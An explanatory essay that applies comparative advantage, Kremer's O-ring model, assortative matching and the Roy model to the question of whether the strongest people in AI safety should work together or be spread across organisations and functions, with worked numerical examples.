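# Should the strongest people in AI safety work together or be spread out? Comparative advantage, O-ring production and superstar models

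## What does it mean to spread or cluster strong people?

The allocation of talent is the problem of deciding who should do which work, and with which colleagues, when very capable people are scarce. It matters for AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, because the field is small and its organisations compete for many of the same people. Economists have studied the problem mostly with firms in mind, and three of their ideas are relevant. Under comparative advantage, each person does the work for which they give up the least value in other work. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) presents a model in which one badly done task can ruin a whole product, and strong people produce most when they work with other strong people. The model is named after the part that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. In superstar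 models, the best person's work can reach a very large audience, so a small difference in talent produces a large difference in effect. These ideas can support different choices for the same person.

Suppose a very good researcher has three job offers. A strong research team wants her as a researcher, and the organisation that houses the team would also take her as head of operations, responsible for hiring, budgets and offices. A weaker organisation wants her for research too, but she would be the only person of her calibre there. Choosing the operations job over the research job on the strong team would change her function, meaning the kind of work she does inside an organisation, but her surroundings would stay much the same. If she joined the weaker organisation instead of the strong team, she would do the same kind of work with different colleagues. People who say the field should spread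 its talent more widely may mean either move, and an argument for one does little to support the other.

The offers could come from different kinds of organisation. Research labs study AI models and develop methods for testing them and making them behave as intended. Policy offices, inside and outside government, draft rules for AI developers and advise on them. Safety nonprofits train newcomers, make grants and keep the field's programmes running, though many also do research or policy work.

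### Which function, and which colleagues

Several writers in AI safety urge capable people to consider roles other than researcher. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes research management as a substantial bottleneck. The job takes some familiarity with the research, interpersonal skill and management experience, and most people who come to AI safety would rather do research than manage it. 80,000 Hours adds that a great research manager often need not be a great researcher, and that the field also lacks executives, such as people who have run a team of thirty or more. Topaz and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists*, find the same shortage among programme managers, operators and leaders of organisations. They attribute it partly to generalists having nowhere to prove themselves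 and no equivalent of the established path of courses and fellowships for aspiring researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that only a few dozen people worldwide make grants in the field.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes people who left promising careers in research or policy and did even more good as fieldbuilders, whose work includes writing courses, finding mentors for newcomers and managing researchers. This is the judgement of an organisation that exists to steer careers, and it doesn't measure what those people would have produced had they stayed. Whether our researcher should take the operations job depends on scarcity and also on what the research team would lose, which is the subject of comparative advantage.

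Clustering means that people work with colleagues of similar skill, so strong people work with each other and less strong people work with one another. Economists call this assortative matching. Mixing means that strong people work with less strong colleagues.

The choice of someone's function can conflict with the choice of their colleagues. Kremer imagines an orchestra whose output is more sensitive to the violinist's skill than to the cellist's. The second most skilled musician might then do best as a cellist in the best orchestra or as a violinist in the second best, depending on how skilled the other musicians are. Kremer considers it harder to assign occupations and workplaces at the same time than to match people whose occupations are already fixed. It therefore helps to hold function constant at first and ask only who should work with whom.

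### Four people, two teams

Four people have skills of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, and they must form two teams of two. Kremer defines skill, q, as the expected share of a product's full value that remains after one worker's task. A skill of 0.9 can mean that someone gets the task right nine times in ten and ruins the product the tenth time, or that someone always delivers nine-tenths of the full value. The first reading is easier to use here. Each team has one project, worth 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The two strong people can work together, or each can work with a colleague with a skill of 0.5.

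Which grouping produces more depends on how the project combines the members' work. A project may need both members to do their parts well. For example, one person designs an experiment, the other writes the code that runs it, and a serious mistake by either makes the result worthless. The team's chance of success is then the product of the two skills.

In other cases, one success may be enough. Two people search separately for a dangerous flaw in an AI system, and the team succeeds if either finds it. The team fails only if both miss it, so its chance of success is 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂).

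Finally, the two may do separate pieces of work whose values simply add up, like two analysts who each write their own briefings.

| How the skills combine | Clustering | Mixing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must succeed (skills multiply) | 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 | 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 | Clustering wins by 0.16 |
| Either member's success is enough | 0.99 + 0.75 = 1.74 | 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.90 | Mixing wins by 0.16 |
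| Skills add | 1.8 + 1.0 = 2.8 | 1.4 + 1.4 = 2.8 | None |

The totals are only comparable within a row. Lower rows have larger totals because their projects are easier or because the team produces two things instead of one.

The gap is 0.16 in both of the first two rows because grouping changes output only through the product of teammates' skills, q₁q₂. The formula for "either is enough" is q₁ + q₂ − q₁q₂, and the skills across both teams sum to 2.8 however people are grouped. The product is therefore the only part that can change, and it is subtracted here rather than added as it is when both members must succeed. For any two skill levels a and b, the gap is a² + b² − 2ab = (a − b)², which here is 0.4² = 0.16. Grouping would not matter if everyone were equally good, and it matters most where a few people are much more skilled than the rest, because the gap grows with the square of the difference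 in skill.

We can use the same numbers to calculate how much a team gains when a person of skill 0.9 replaces one of skill 0.5. If both members must succeed, the gain is 0.36 with a strong colleague (from 0.45 to 0.81) but only 0.20 with a less strong one (from 0.25 to 0.45). If either member's success is enough, the gain is 0.04 with a strong colleague, who would probably have succeeded anyway, and 0.20 with a less strong one. If skills add, the gain is 0.40 on any team.

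Workers or tasks are complements when more skill in one raises the value of more skill in the other, and substitutes when it lowers that value. The word "substitute" is slightly misleading, since in everyday speech it means someone who can take your place. A researcher can be very hard to replace and still be a substitute for her colleague in this technical sense, because the team does not need her when the colleague succeeds.

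### The general rule

The rule behind the example uses the cross derivative of a team's output. Let f(x, y) be the output of a team whose members have skills x and y. The cross derivative, ∂²f/∂x∂y, measures how the gain from a little more skill in one member changes as the other member becomes more skilled. It is +1 when skills multiply, −1 when one member's success is enough, and 0 when skills add. For teams of two, clustering produces the highest total output if the cross derivative is positive, and mixing does if it is negative. If it is zero, the grouping doesn't affect the total.

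The result goes back to Becker (1974), who asked in *A Theory of Marriage* when likes marry likes and when opposites marry. Becker treated a household as a small producer whose output includes meals, children, companionship and health. If raising a trait in both partners adds more to output than the sum of raising it in each partner alone, then total output over all marriages is greatest when high marries high and low marries low. If it adds less, total output is greatest when high marries low.

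Becker credits the proof to William Brock, and Kremer cites it when he applies the result to workers in firms. The argument is a swap. Take a less and a more skilled person on one side, x₁ < x₂, and the same on the other, y₁ < y₂. If the cross derivative is positive, the step up from x₁ to x₂ is worth more beside the stronger partner:

f(x₂, y₁) − f(x₁, y₁) < f(x₂, y₂) − f(x₁, y₂)

Moving terms across gives

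f(x₁, y₂) + f(x₂, y₁) < f(x₁, y₁) + f(x₂, y₂)

The left side is the total output of the two mixed pairs, and the right side is the total output of the two clustered pairs. So whenever a stronger person has a weaker partner than a less strong person does, swapping their partners raises total output. These swaps remain possible until everyone is paired in order of skill. If the cross derivative is negative, the inequality reverses, and every swap that undoes clustering raises total output.

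Brock's proof concerns two separate groups, men and women, whereas the four people above come from one pool. The difference doesn't matter much because, as Gola (2024) points out in *The Pond Dilemma with Heterogeneous Relative Concerns*, sorting a single pool into pairs is equivalent to matching two groups with the same mix of traits.

Kremer notes that strong people still belong together when returns to skill diminish, provided that the cross derivative stays positive. The rule also extends to people's backgrounds. Prat (1998), in *How Homogeneous Should a Team Be?*, found that a manager should fill every job with people of the same background when the jobs are complements in this sense. Whether to mix backgrounds is a separate question from whether to cluster strong people, because two equally skilled people may have entirely different training, so a team of strong people need not be a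 team of similar people.

### Backups and larger teams

An arrangement is redundant if it works when any one of several people or safeguards succeeds. Safety engineers also call this the Swiss-cheese model, because every slice has holes but a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. Kremer gives the case of two pilots, one of whom serves as a backup for the other, and concludes that the most skilled pilot should fly with the least skilled, who most needs a good backup.

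The redundancy figures hold only if the two people fail independently, but colleagues who learned the same methods may well miss the same things. In the extreme case, the weaker member never catches anything the stronger one would miss, so each team is exactly as good as its better member. Clustering then yields 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 and mixing yields 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, so the advantage of mixing rises from 0.16 to 0.40. Any backup is less useful when teammates miss the same things, and in this case a second strong person adds nothing to a team that already has one.

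With complements, the organiser can still form teams of more than two by ranking everyone by skill and filling one team after another from the top. With substitutes there is no equally simple method, because three people cannot all be one another's opposites. In *Sorting with Team Formation*, Boerma, Tsyvinski and Zimin (2021) studied a case where two workers join a firm, the firms' projects differ in value, and either worker may solve the problem. The best assignment equalises the expected loss across teams where it can, and does not consistently match like with like or like with unlike.

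The four-person example shows why equal losses are best. The four people's chances of failure are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the two teams' chances of failure multiply to 0.0025 however the people are grouped. Two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Mixing gives both teams a 0.05 chance of failure, or 0.10 in total, while clustering gives them 0.01 and 0.25, or 0.26 in total. *Matching Information* (Chade and Eeckhout, 2012) similarly concludes that teams of experts who pool what they know should each contain a range of ability. The advice to spread strong people out therefore still holds for larger teams of substitutes, though it no longer determines exactly who should work with whom.

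### Total output as the yardstick

All of these comparisons rank groupings by the total output of their teams, not by the output of the best one. When either member's success is enough, clustering creates the best single team in the table, at 0.99, but still gives the lower total. Becker gives an example with two men and two women. The most productive possible couple would yield 9, but the remaining couple would yield 4, for a total of 13. The other pairing yields 8 and 7, for a total of 15.

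Wages are a poor guide to the best grouping because people also care how they compare with their colleagues. Gola models workers who differ in how much they want to out-earn a co-worker. A less skilled worker who strongly wants status may turn down a highly skilled partner, or accept only for extra pay, even though the pair would produce more than any alternative. The teams that form may therefore not be the most productive ones, and a strong research group may exist because strong researchers like each other's company.

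The total also doesn't measure fairness. When skills multiply, clustering leaves one team with a success rate of 0.25, but that team and the people who depend on it count no more in the total than anyone else.

Adding the two outputs also assumes that a failure in one team leaves the other's work intact. If one failure would spoil both projects, the outputs should be multiplied instead. In the earlier example, where both members of a team must succeed, clustering then gives 0.81 × 0.25 and mixing gives 0.45 × 0.45. Both equal 0.2025, so putting the strong people together no longer has an advantage.

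## Why would comparative advantage spread strong people across functions?

A very able person may have an absolute advantage in every function, meaning she is better at each than anyone else available, but she has time for only one. She can't have a comparative advantage in every function, because that depends on what she gives up to do each one. If she gives up less research per unit of operations than a colleague does, she must give up more operations per unit of research.

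### From countries to colleagues

The argument comes from trade theory. Ricardo (1817), in *On Foreign Trade*, supposed that a lot of cloth takes the labour of 100 men for a year in England and 90 in Portugal, while a lot of wine takes 120 in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal is better at making both, but it gives up 1.125 lots of wine for each lot of cloth it makes, while England gives up only 0.83. If each country makes one lot of each good, they make two lots of each in total. If the same workers specialise, England makes 2.2 lots of cloth and Portugal makes 2.125 lots of wine.

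In a footnote Ricardo applies the idea to two men who can both make shoes and hats. One is 20 per cent better than the other at hats and 33 per cent better at shoes. Ricardo concludes that both gain if the better man makes only shoes and the other makes only hats.

Suppose Ana and Ben work for the same AI safety organisation. In a year, Ana can produce 10 units of research or 8 of operations, and Ben can produce 4 of research or 2 of operations. Ana is better at both, but she gives up 1.25 units of research for each unit of operations, while Ben gives up 2. She therefore has the comparative advantage in operations, and he has it in research.

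Where Ana should work also depends on how much each kind of output is worth. With Ana in operations and Ben in research, the organisation gets 4 units of research and 8 of operations. With the jobs reversed, it gets 10 of research and 2 of operations. Moving Ana into operations therefore loses 6 units of research and gains 6 of operations. If the two outputs simply add, the move is better only if a unit of operations is worth more than a unit of research.

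Ricardo's countries got more of both goods because they could divide their labour as finely as they liked. Ana and Ben could do something similar if they could split jobs. Ana could spend a quarter of her year on operations while Ben did only research, and the organisation would get 11.5 units of research and the same 2 units of operations. But head of operations is usually a full-time job, so someone has to decide what each function is worth.

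### What the two functions are worth together

80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* says that comparative advantage doesn't matter when the values of people's work simply add up. In that case, everyone should do whatever is most valuable at the margin, even if that puts them all in one function. Comparative advantage matters when each extra person in a function adds less than the last, or when the functions are complements. The article's simple formulas illustrate this and give the following results for Ana and Ben, where R is total research and O is total operations.

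| How the functions combine | Ana in operations, Ben in research | Ana in research, Ben in operations | Both in research | Both in operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs add (R + O) | 12 | 12 | 14 | 10 |
| Diminishing returns (√R + √O) | 4.8 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Functions multiply (R × O) | 32 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Increasing returns (R² + O²) | 80 | 104 | 196 | 100 |

As in the earlier table, the totals are comparable only within a row. If the functions multiply, putting Ana in operations gives a total of 32 rather than 20. Research is worth little if the organisation can't hire or pay its researchers, and good operations are worth little without research to support, so complementarity between functions strengthens the case for moving her. Increasing returns weaken that case. Each extra unit of research is then worth more than the last, so both people should do research.

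When research and operations multiply, we also don't need to decide how much research a unit of operations is worth. Ana is better placed in operations if her operations output times Ben's research output exceeds her research times his operations. Dividing both sides by the product of their operations outputs leaves Ben's 4/2 to compare with Ana's 10/8, and these ratios are the research each gives up per unit of operations. Ricardo's test therefore always finds the better assignment when two functions multiply and each needs one person.

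Ricardo's test, which compares what each person gives up per unit of output, can fail when outputs add and each function has room for only one person. In an 80,000 Hours example, Carlie would produce 2 units of impact in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave would produce 1 or 4. Dave should do research, because 7 + 1 is more than 2 + 4, and 80,000 Hours calls research his comparative advantage. But Carlie gives up 3.5 units of outreach per unit of research and Dave gives up 4, so Ricardo's test would assign research to Carlie. 80,000 Hours defines comparative advantage more broadly, as the job in which someone has most impact once people coordinate. Career advice may use either definition.

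### Roy's village

Someone has to assign Ana and Ben to jobs unless wages lead them to the right ones. The economist A. D. Roy described in 1951 how people sort themselves between occupations. In the version in Taber's *The Roy Model* (2015), a village has hunters and fishermen, a person's wage is their catch times its price, and everyone takes the job that pays them more. If pay matched the value of the work, Ana would choose operations once a unit of it was worth more than 1.25 units of research, and Ben would do so once it was worth more than 2. Between those prices, Ana would choose operations and Ben would choose research, which is the right job for each, without any planning.

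Autor (2026), in *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model*, stresses that only comparative advantage determines who chooses which occupation. The best hunter in the village will fish if the fish she could catch are worth more than the game. In this model, the best researcher can therefore end up in operations.

Comparative advantage can also gather the strongest people in research. Suppose three people could produce 1, 4 and 16 units of research, or 1, 2 and 4 units of operations. They rank the same in both, but the gaps are wider in research. If a unit of operations is worth three of research, the two weaker people do operations and the strongest does research, even though she is also the best at operations. If operations became scarcer and its value rose, she would be the last to move there. Taber shows that when skills in two occupations are perfectly correlated, the people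 who are best at both go into the one where skill varies more in proportional terms. Ana goes into operations because she is four times as good as Ben there and only two and a half times as good in research.

Perfect correlation is an extreme assumption. Autor works out the general case, in which the logarithms of people's skills follow bell curves. Suppose that, on this log scale, research skill varies twice as much as operations skill. If the correlation between them is below 0.5, the people who choose each function are on average better at it than the population. Above 0.5, this is still true of research, but the people who choose operations are on average worse at operations than the population. Comparative advantage will therefore spread strong people into a scarce function only if skill makes enough difference there, or if skill in that function is only weakly correlated with research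 skill.

### How the argument reached AI safety

The argument came to AI safety largely through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied many of the field's staff. In March 2018, Todd and Duda's *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism* placed operations among the movement's highest-impact roles at the time. A month later, D_M_x generalised the case in *Comparative advantage in the talent market* (2018), a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. D_M_x advised people to ask which traits the movement was short of and to fill the gap if they had one, so someone as good at research as their peers should still consider operations. D_M_x also advised people to work on causes they did not rank first if their skills fitted those causes better.

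80,000 Hours' *Operations management in high-impact organisations* applies the argument to individual choices. It rejects the inference "I'm good at research, so I should do research" because someone who is good at research compared with the public may not be good compared with others who want the same job, and someone who is good even by that standard may be better still at operations. It adds that people often fail to notice a talent for operations because school compares them on academic skills.

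Its evidence for a shortage is weaker than its reasoning. In a 2017 survey, leaders of effective altruism organisations named the skills that their organisations and the movement most needed. They mentioned operations 23 times, and generalist research and management 33 times each. 80,000 Hours thought researchers were perhaps needed even more than operations staff, though it warned that the bar for succeeding as a researcher was higher than it first seemed. The claim of a shortage also applied to a particular time. In January 2021, Eli_Nathan observed in *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations* that people in the movement discussed operations careers less than they had a couple of years before.

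80,000 Hours currently recommends fieldbuilding even to people who would suit research or policy. It reports an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, two fieldbuilding organisations, that fellowships will train about 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026 and only about 300 people for other work. These figures describe only supply, so they can't show that research is crowded without a count of the useful jobs in each function. The guide also quotes Jake McKinnon, a former student organiser, as saying "If you think you'd be good at almost anything, do fieldbuilding." But being good at almost anything is an absolute advantage. It supports fieldbuilding only if the person's lead over others is larger there, or if fieldbuilders are scarce enough that her work would be worth more there than elsewhere.

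### Valuing the work

Unless the functions' outputs multiply together, the argument needs a value for each function's output. Ana's choice between the two jobs depends on whether a unit of operations is worth more or less than a unit of research, so a modest error in those values can reverse the answer.

The available estimates are not that precise. In the 2017 survey, leaders also estimated what a recent senior hire was worth over three years, measured in donations. 80,000 Hours reports an average of $7.6 million, or $3.6 million without one outlier, and a median of $1 million. The survey did not separate operations staff from researchers, which is the comparison Ana needs. One manager, Kyle Scott of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, valued a good operations hire at $300,000 in a junior role and $5 million in a senior one, but 80,000 Hours calls such figures highly approximate.

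Fieldbuilding is even harder to value separately, because its product is other people's careers. 80,000 Hours calculates that BlueDot Impact, a team of seven that runs courses on AI safety, may have produced the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. Nearly 1,000 of its former students work full time in the field, and the calculation assumes that the courses made each of them about 10 per cent more likely to join it. At 5 per cent, the figure would be about 50. Either figure gives only an average for the existing team, and we can't infer from it what an eighth member would add. If most of those careers are in research, the value of fieldbuilding also falls when research becomes crowded.

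Salaries might stand in for these values, as they do in Roy's village, but charities don't pay people according to their social impact. Some academic institutes can't even raise pay to match their own needs, because the university sets it.

### Knowing who would do what

Ana also has to know what she and Ben can do, and what Ben will do when she moves. This is easiest when two people know each other and are choosing between the same two jobs. 80,000 Hours describes such a case from its early days, when Benjamin Todd and his colleague Matt were each deciding whether to run the organisation or to earn money elsewhere and fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and that Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive, even though he might have had more impact by earning if Matt's choice were set aside.

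Most applicants don't know who would fill the job they turn down. If Ana takes the operations job, Ben may take the research post, but if she stays in research, a third person may take operations. 80,000 Hours suggests asking hiring managers how much the next candidate would achieve and what that person would otherwise do. It also warns applicants against comparing themselves with the wrong group. They overrate a skill that is common in the field if they compare themselves with the public, and may dismiss one that the field lacks if they compare themselves with talented friends.

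The best role for each person also depends on what others choose. If Ben insists on operations, Ana should stay in research, because an organisation with two operations staff and no researchers produces nothing when output is the product of the two functions. A role can also go unfilled because everyone assumes it suits someone else better. In *Some stories about comparative advantage*, Kuhn wondered why so few people seemed to want to work at the Centre for Effective Altruism. One possible reason was that people thought the work valuable but each assumed it was someone else's comparative advantage.

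Comparative advantages change as people learn and newcomers arrive. Effective Altruism Concepts' *comparative advantage* cautions that focusing on current skills can encourage a fixed mindset. A move can also be hard to undo. 80,000 Hours says that going from operations into research doesn't normally work, and finds that people move from direct work into fieldbuilding more easily than back. A researcher who moves into operations to fill a temporary shortage may therefore still be there after the shortage has passed. This is a reason to require a larger expected gain for moving someone out of research than for keeping her there.

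### Colleagues who change each other's output

In the example so far, Ana produces 10 units of research regardless of where she works or with whom. Suppose her advice also lets the other researchers produce an extra 6 units, which are lost if she leaves, and that Ben has no such effect. Moving Ana to operations would then give up 16 units of research to gain 8 units of operations, or 2 for each unit gained, the same as for Ben. If her effect on the other researchers is any larger, Ben has the comparative advantage in operations. An excellent head of operations also makes colleagues more productive, so Ana's effect on others may need to be counted in both jobs.

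Autor discusses a Roy model in which specialisation produces such effects. Hospitals can treat a heart attack with surgery or drugs, and they get better at the treatment they use more. A patient poorly suited to surgery might do best at a hospital that specialises in drugs, but surgery can still be the right choice at a hospital that has become very good at it. By analogy, a person better suited to operations might still do more good as a researcher in a place with a strong research group.

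Ricardo saw that his argument for dividing work between countries depended on people and capital staying where they were. If they moved freely, he wrote, it would be better to make both the wine and the cloth in Portugal, where each took less labour. If a strong research team raises the output of whoever joins it, as Portugal would for English clothmakers, there is a case for moving people to that team instead of giving each place its own speciality. Kremer's O-ring model assumes this dependence on colleagues, so we can't predict Ana's output without knowing who she works with.

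## Why does O-ring production put the best people together?

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and the failure of one kind, the O-rings, destroyed it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that these seals failed to hold back hot gas at a joint in the right solid rocket motor. It found no sign that anything else on the shuttle had contributed. Kremer saw the same pattern in business. Clothes with slight flaws sell at half price, and a company with excellent design, manufacturing and accounting can still fail because of bad marketing.

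Kremer expresses the idea as a formula for a firm's expected output, E(y):

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

The firm has n tasks, each done by one worker, and q₁ to qₙ are the workers' skills. B is output per worker when the firm has one unit of capital and everyone does their task perfectly. The firm's capital, k, would include computing power in an AI lab, and the exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly output responds to capital. The formula contains n because a firm with more tasks also has more workers, so dividing by n gives output per worker.

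In O-ring production, output depends on the product of the workers' skills. Collins (2013) points out in *Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development* that a firm with nine flawless workers and one who fails half the time produces half of what it could. The other nine can't make up the loss by doing their own tasks better.

### Small differences over many tasks

The table shows how much of the full value two teams can each expect to keep as the number of tasks grows. The members of each team are equally skilled, and both teams have the same capital.

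| Number of tasks | Everyone at 0.95 | Everyone at 0.90 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1.72 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 2.95 |

With ten tasks, a skill difference of about 6 per cent becomes an output difference of 72 per cent. Capital widens the gap further because skilled workers waste less of the equipment they use, so it is profitable to give them more of it. Once capital has gone where it earns most, output per worker rises with skill to the power n/(1 − α). If α is one third, the stronger ten-task team produces 2.25 times as much as the weaker one.

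Dividing a job into smaller steps doesn't change these results. Kremer notes that a waiter's job can count as one task with a skill of 0.97, or as three tasks (taking the order, serving the food, collecting the money) with a skill of about 0.99 each. The results depend on how many ways the work can go wrong. A more ambitious project usually has more of them, and Kremer shows that the most skilled workers should therefore take on the most complex work. If B, the value of each task when everything goes right, grows with the square root of the number of tasks, and we ignore capital, people with a skill of 0.95 do best with a project of ten tasks, and people with a skill of 0.90 with a project of five.

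### Bidding for the tenth person

Suppose two teams each need a tenth member for a project worth $1 million if everything goes right. One team has nine people with a skill of 0.95, and the other has nine with a skill of 0.90. There are two candidates, one at 0.95 and one at 0.90.

In the stronger team, the other nine members' work preserves 0.63 of the project's value on average, so hiring the better candidate adds 0.05 × 0.63 of the full value, or about $31,500. In the weaker team, the other nine preserve only 0.39, so she adds about $19,400. The stronger team can therefore afford to offer her more, and total output is about $12,000 higher if she joins it rather than the weaker team.

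The gain from a little more skill in one worker equals nBk^α times the product of all the other workers' skills. This gain rises as the others become more skilled, and this positive cross derivative makes clustering best. Kremer shows that when firms with this kind of production compete for workers, each firm ends up with staff of a single skill level, and no other arrangement would produce more in total. For example, there are no famous chefs at McDonald's or teenage waiters at Maxim's. Firms with weak staff survive because they pay less.

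The model also explains why a strong team may refuse a cheap but less skilled applicant. Kremer's example is a construction firm that needs a bricklayer as good as its carpenters, electricians and plumbers, and will interview many people to find one. If the stronger team above hired someone with a skill of 0.5 instead of 0.95, the project's expected value would fall from about $599,000 to $315,000. The less skilled applicant would be worth hiring only if he cost at least $284,000 less.

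Bidding sorts people this way only if better work brings in more money. A nonprofit that lives on grants may earn little or no extra money when its research improves, so it may be unable to outbid a weaker organisation for someone who would contribute more at the nonprofit. The best grouping under the O-ring model is still the same, but donors, managers and candidates have to bring it about.

### Putting the strongest person last

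In the basic model, the order of the tasks doesn't matter. Kremer also considers work that passes through stages, where people can spot a spoiled item and stop working on it. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared a canvas and another painted most of a figure. If the figure was acceptable, Rembrandt painted the face and hands. A mistake in the face wasted everything the assistants had done, far more than a mistake on the bare canvas did.

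The most skilled people should therefore work on the latest stages. Let pᵢ be the value of an item that has come through stage i, which rises from stage to stage because the item contains more work. Suppose the worker at a later stage, i, is less skilled than the worker at an earlier stage, j (qᵢ < qⱼ). If they swap places, their total income rises by (pᵢ − pⱼ)(qⱼ − qᵢ), which is positive because both factors are positive.

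We can see the effect with two analysts whose skills are 0.9 and 0.5. Each report has two stages, a draft and a final version, and each analyst has time for 100 stages a year. They discard spoiled drafts, and anyone with time left over uses it to write whole reports alone.

| Arrangement | Sound reports a year |
|---|---|
| Each analyst does both stages alone | 59 |
| The stronger drafts, the weaker finishes | 47 |
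| The weaker drafts, the stronger finishes | 66 |

In the best arrangement, the weaker analyst writes 100 drafts, of which 50 are good. The stronger analyst turns these into 45 sound reports in half a year and uses the other half to produce another 21 alone. In the worst arrangement, the weaker analyst spends most of the year turning the stronger analyst's drafts into reports, and ruins half of the good ones.

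Here the strong person does more good by finishing a weaker colleague's work than by working alone, so the sequential version can favour mixing. Kremer compares this version to a hierarchy, because one person at a late stage works with several at earlier ones. But the advantage of mixing depends on finding bad drafts early. If nobody can tell a bad draft from a good one until the report is finished, the analysts produce 45 sound reports working together, in either order, and 53 working separately.

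### Strong people in every function

When skills multiply, an organisation can't do well with excellent researchers and mediocre staff elsewhere. Kremer imagines an economy in which everyone's skill at two tasks, such as accounting and machine maintenance, falls by half. Output falls by 75 per cent, and so does the gain from extra skill at any other task. By the same arithmetic, if an AI safety organisation's management and operations each worked half as well, a better researcher would add only a quarter as much. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb find the same dependence between tasks when machines do some of them.

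O-ring production therefore favours putting strong people in every role in the same organisation. Kremer illustrates this with secretaries, who earn more at investment banks and major law firms than at retail banks and local law offices. If a secretary's mistake can damage an important case, the firm with the best lawyers gains most from having the best secretary.

The pay gap fits the model but isn't strong evidence for it. Kremer mentions two other explanations, that firms want to be fair to all their staff and that profitable industries share their gains with workers. In *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, the economists and podcast hosts Benzell and Fradkin were somewhat more convinced after rereading the paper that this logic is a major force within firms. They still doubted that it was the main reason some countries are richer than others. Fradkin also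 raised a counterexample from basketball, where the biggest stars play for different teams.

Buying in its weaker functions helps an organisation only if the supplier is good. *O-ring production networks* reports that Turkish firms with skilled workforces tend to trade with each other, and do so more when demand from rich countries rises. Where good suppliers are missing, a firm may have to do the work itself. Kremer describes how McDonald's arranged its own beef production in Russia because it couldn't buy good enough beef there and wasn't allowed to import it. But doing more in-house adds tasks that can go wrong.

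### When should a strong researcher take the operations job?

Staffing every function with strong people may require someone to take a job she does less well. Suppose two organisations each need one researcher and one operator, and each organisation's output is the researcher's skill times the operator's. Two strong people each have a research skill of 0.9 and an operations skill of x. Two other people each have a skill of 0.5 in both jobs.

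If the two strong people work together, one does research and the other runs operations, and their organisation produces 0.9x. The other two people produce 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the strong people instead do research in separate organisations, each works with an operator at 0.5, and each organisation produces 0.45, for a total of 0.90. Working together is better if x is more than about 0.72, because 0.9x + 0.25 is then more than 0.90.

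| Strong people's operations skill (x) | Joining forces | Separate research posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Ricardo's test, which compares what each person gives up, would keep both strong people in research whenever x is below 0.9. For each unit of operations skill, a strong person gives up 0.9/x units of research skill, which is more than 1, while the others give up exactly 1. Yet when x is between 0.72 and 0.9, total output is higher if one of the strong people runs operations. The test works for dividing two jobs between two people in the same organisation, but it leaves out the fact that a good operator is worth more beside a good researcher, which matters once people can also choose their organisation. Comparative advantage outweighs the gain from clustering only when the strong person is much worse at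 operations than at research.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar exception when firms divide a sequence of steps between people and AI. Firms may still give AI a step that people are relatively better suited to if AI does the neighbouring steps.

The threshold depends on how skilled the other available people are. If the strong people have a research skill of s and the others have a skill of w at both jobs, putting the strong people together produces more in total when x is greater than 2w − w²/s. With s still at 0.9, raising the others' skill from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the threshold to 0.86. The weaker pair would then produce more together, but the two strong researchers would gain even more from working apart with better operators. Lowering the others' skill to 0.3 reduces the threshold to 0.50. The case for moving a strong researcher into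 operations is therefore strongest when the other available operators are poor.

The strong operator needn't be a former researcher, just as a law firm's best secretary needn't be a lawyer. If two specialists with an operations skill of 0.8 were available, each strong researcher could work with one of them, and the two organisations would produce 0.72 each, or 1.44 in total. Moving one of the strong researchers to operations would then lower the total, even if they were just as good at operations.

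The calculation also treats research and operations as equally sensitive to skill. Kremer and Maskin (1996), in *Wage Inequality and Segregation by Skill*, show that if one role is more sensitive than the other, mixing stronger and weaker people can be better when their skills are close.

### Work that two ordinary people can do

The O-ring model assumes that quantity can't replace quality. Kremer gives the examples of chefs, quarterbacks and advertising copywriters, since two mediocre ones can't replace one good one. 80,000 Hours says that some AI safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants but only a few have what employers are looking for, and that the best candidate is often much better than the next. That is a reason to think quality is hard to replace in those jobs, but an organisation also has plenty of work that many people can do.

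*The O-ring sector and the Foolproof sector* (Jones, 2013) adds this second kind of work to the model. In the foolproof sector, two mediocre workers provide as much labour as one excellent worker. Jones's examples are gardening, house cleaning and basic accounting. Jones contrasts these with making microchips and with high-level law and finance, where one weak link can destroy the product's value.

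Output in the foolproof sector depends on the sum of the workers' skills, and each extra unit of skill adds less than the last. Someone with a skill of 0.9 produces and earns 90 per cent as much there as someone with a skill of 1. In O-ring work with two tasks, a pair with skills of 0.9 would produce only 81 per cent as much as a pair with skills of 1. Less skilled people therefore do better in the foolproof sector, unless so many of them work there that its wages fall too far.

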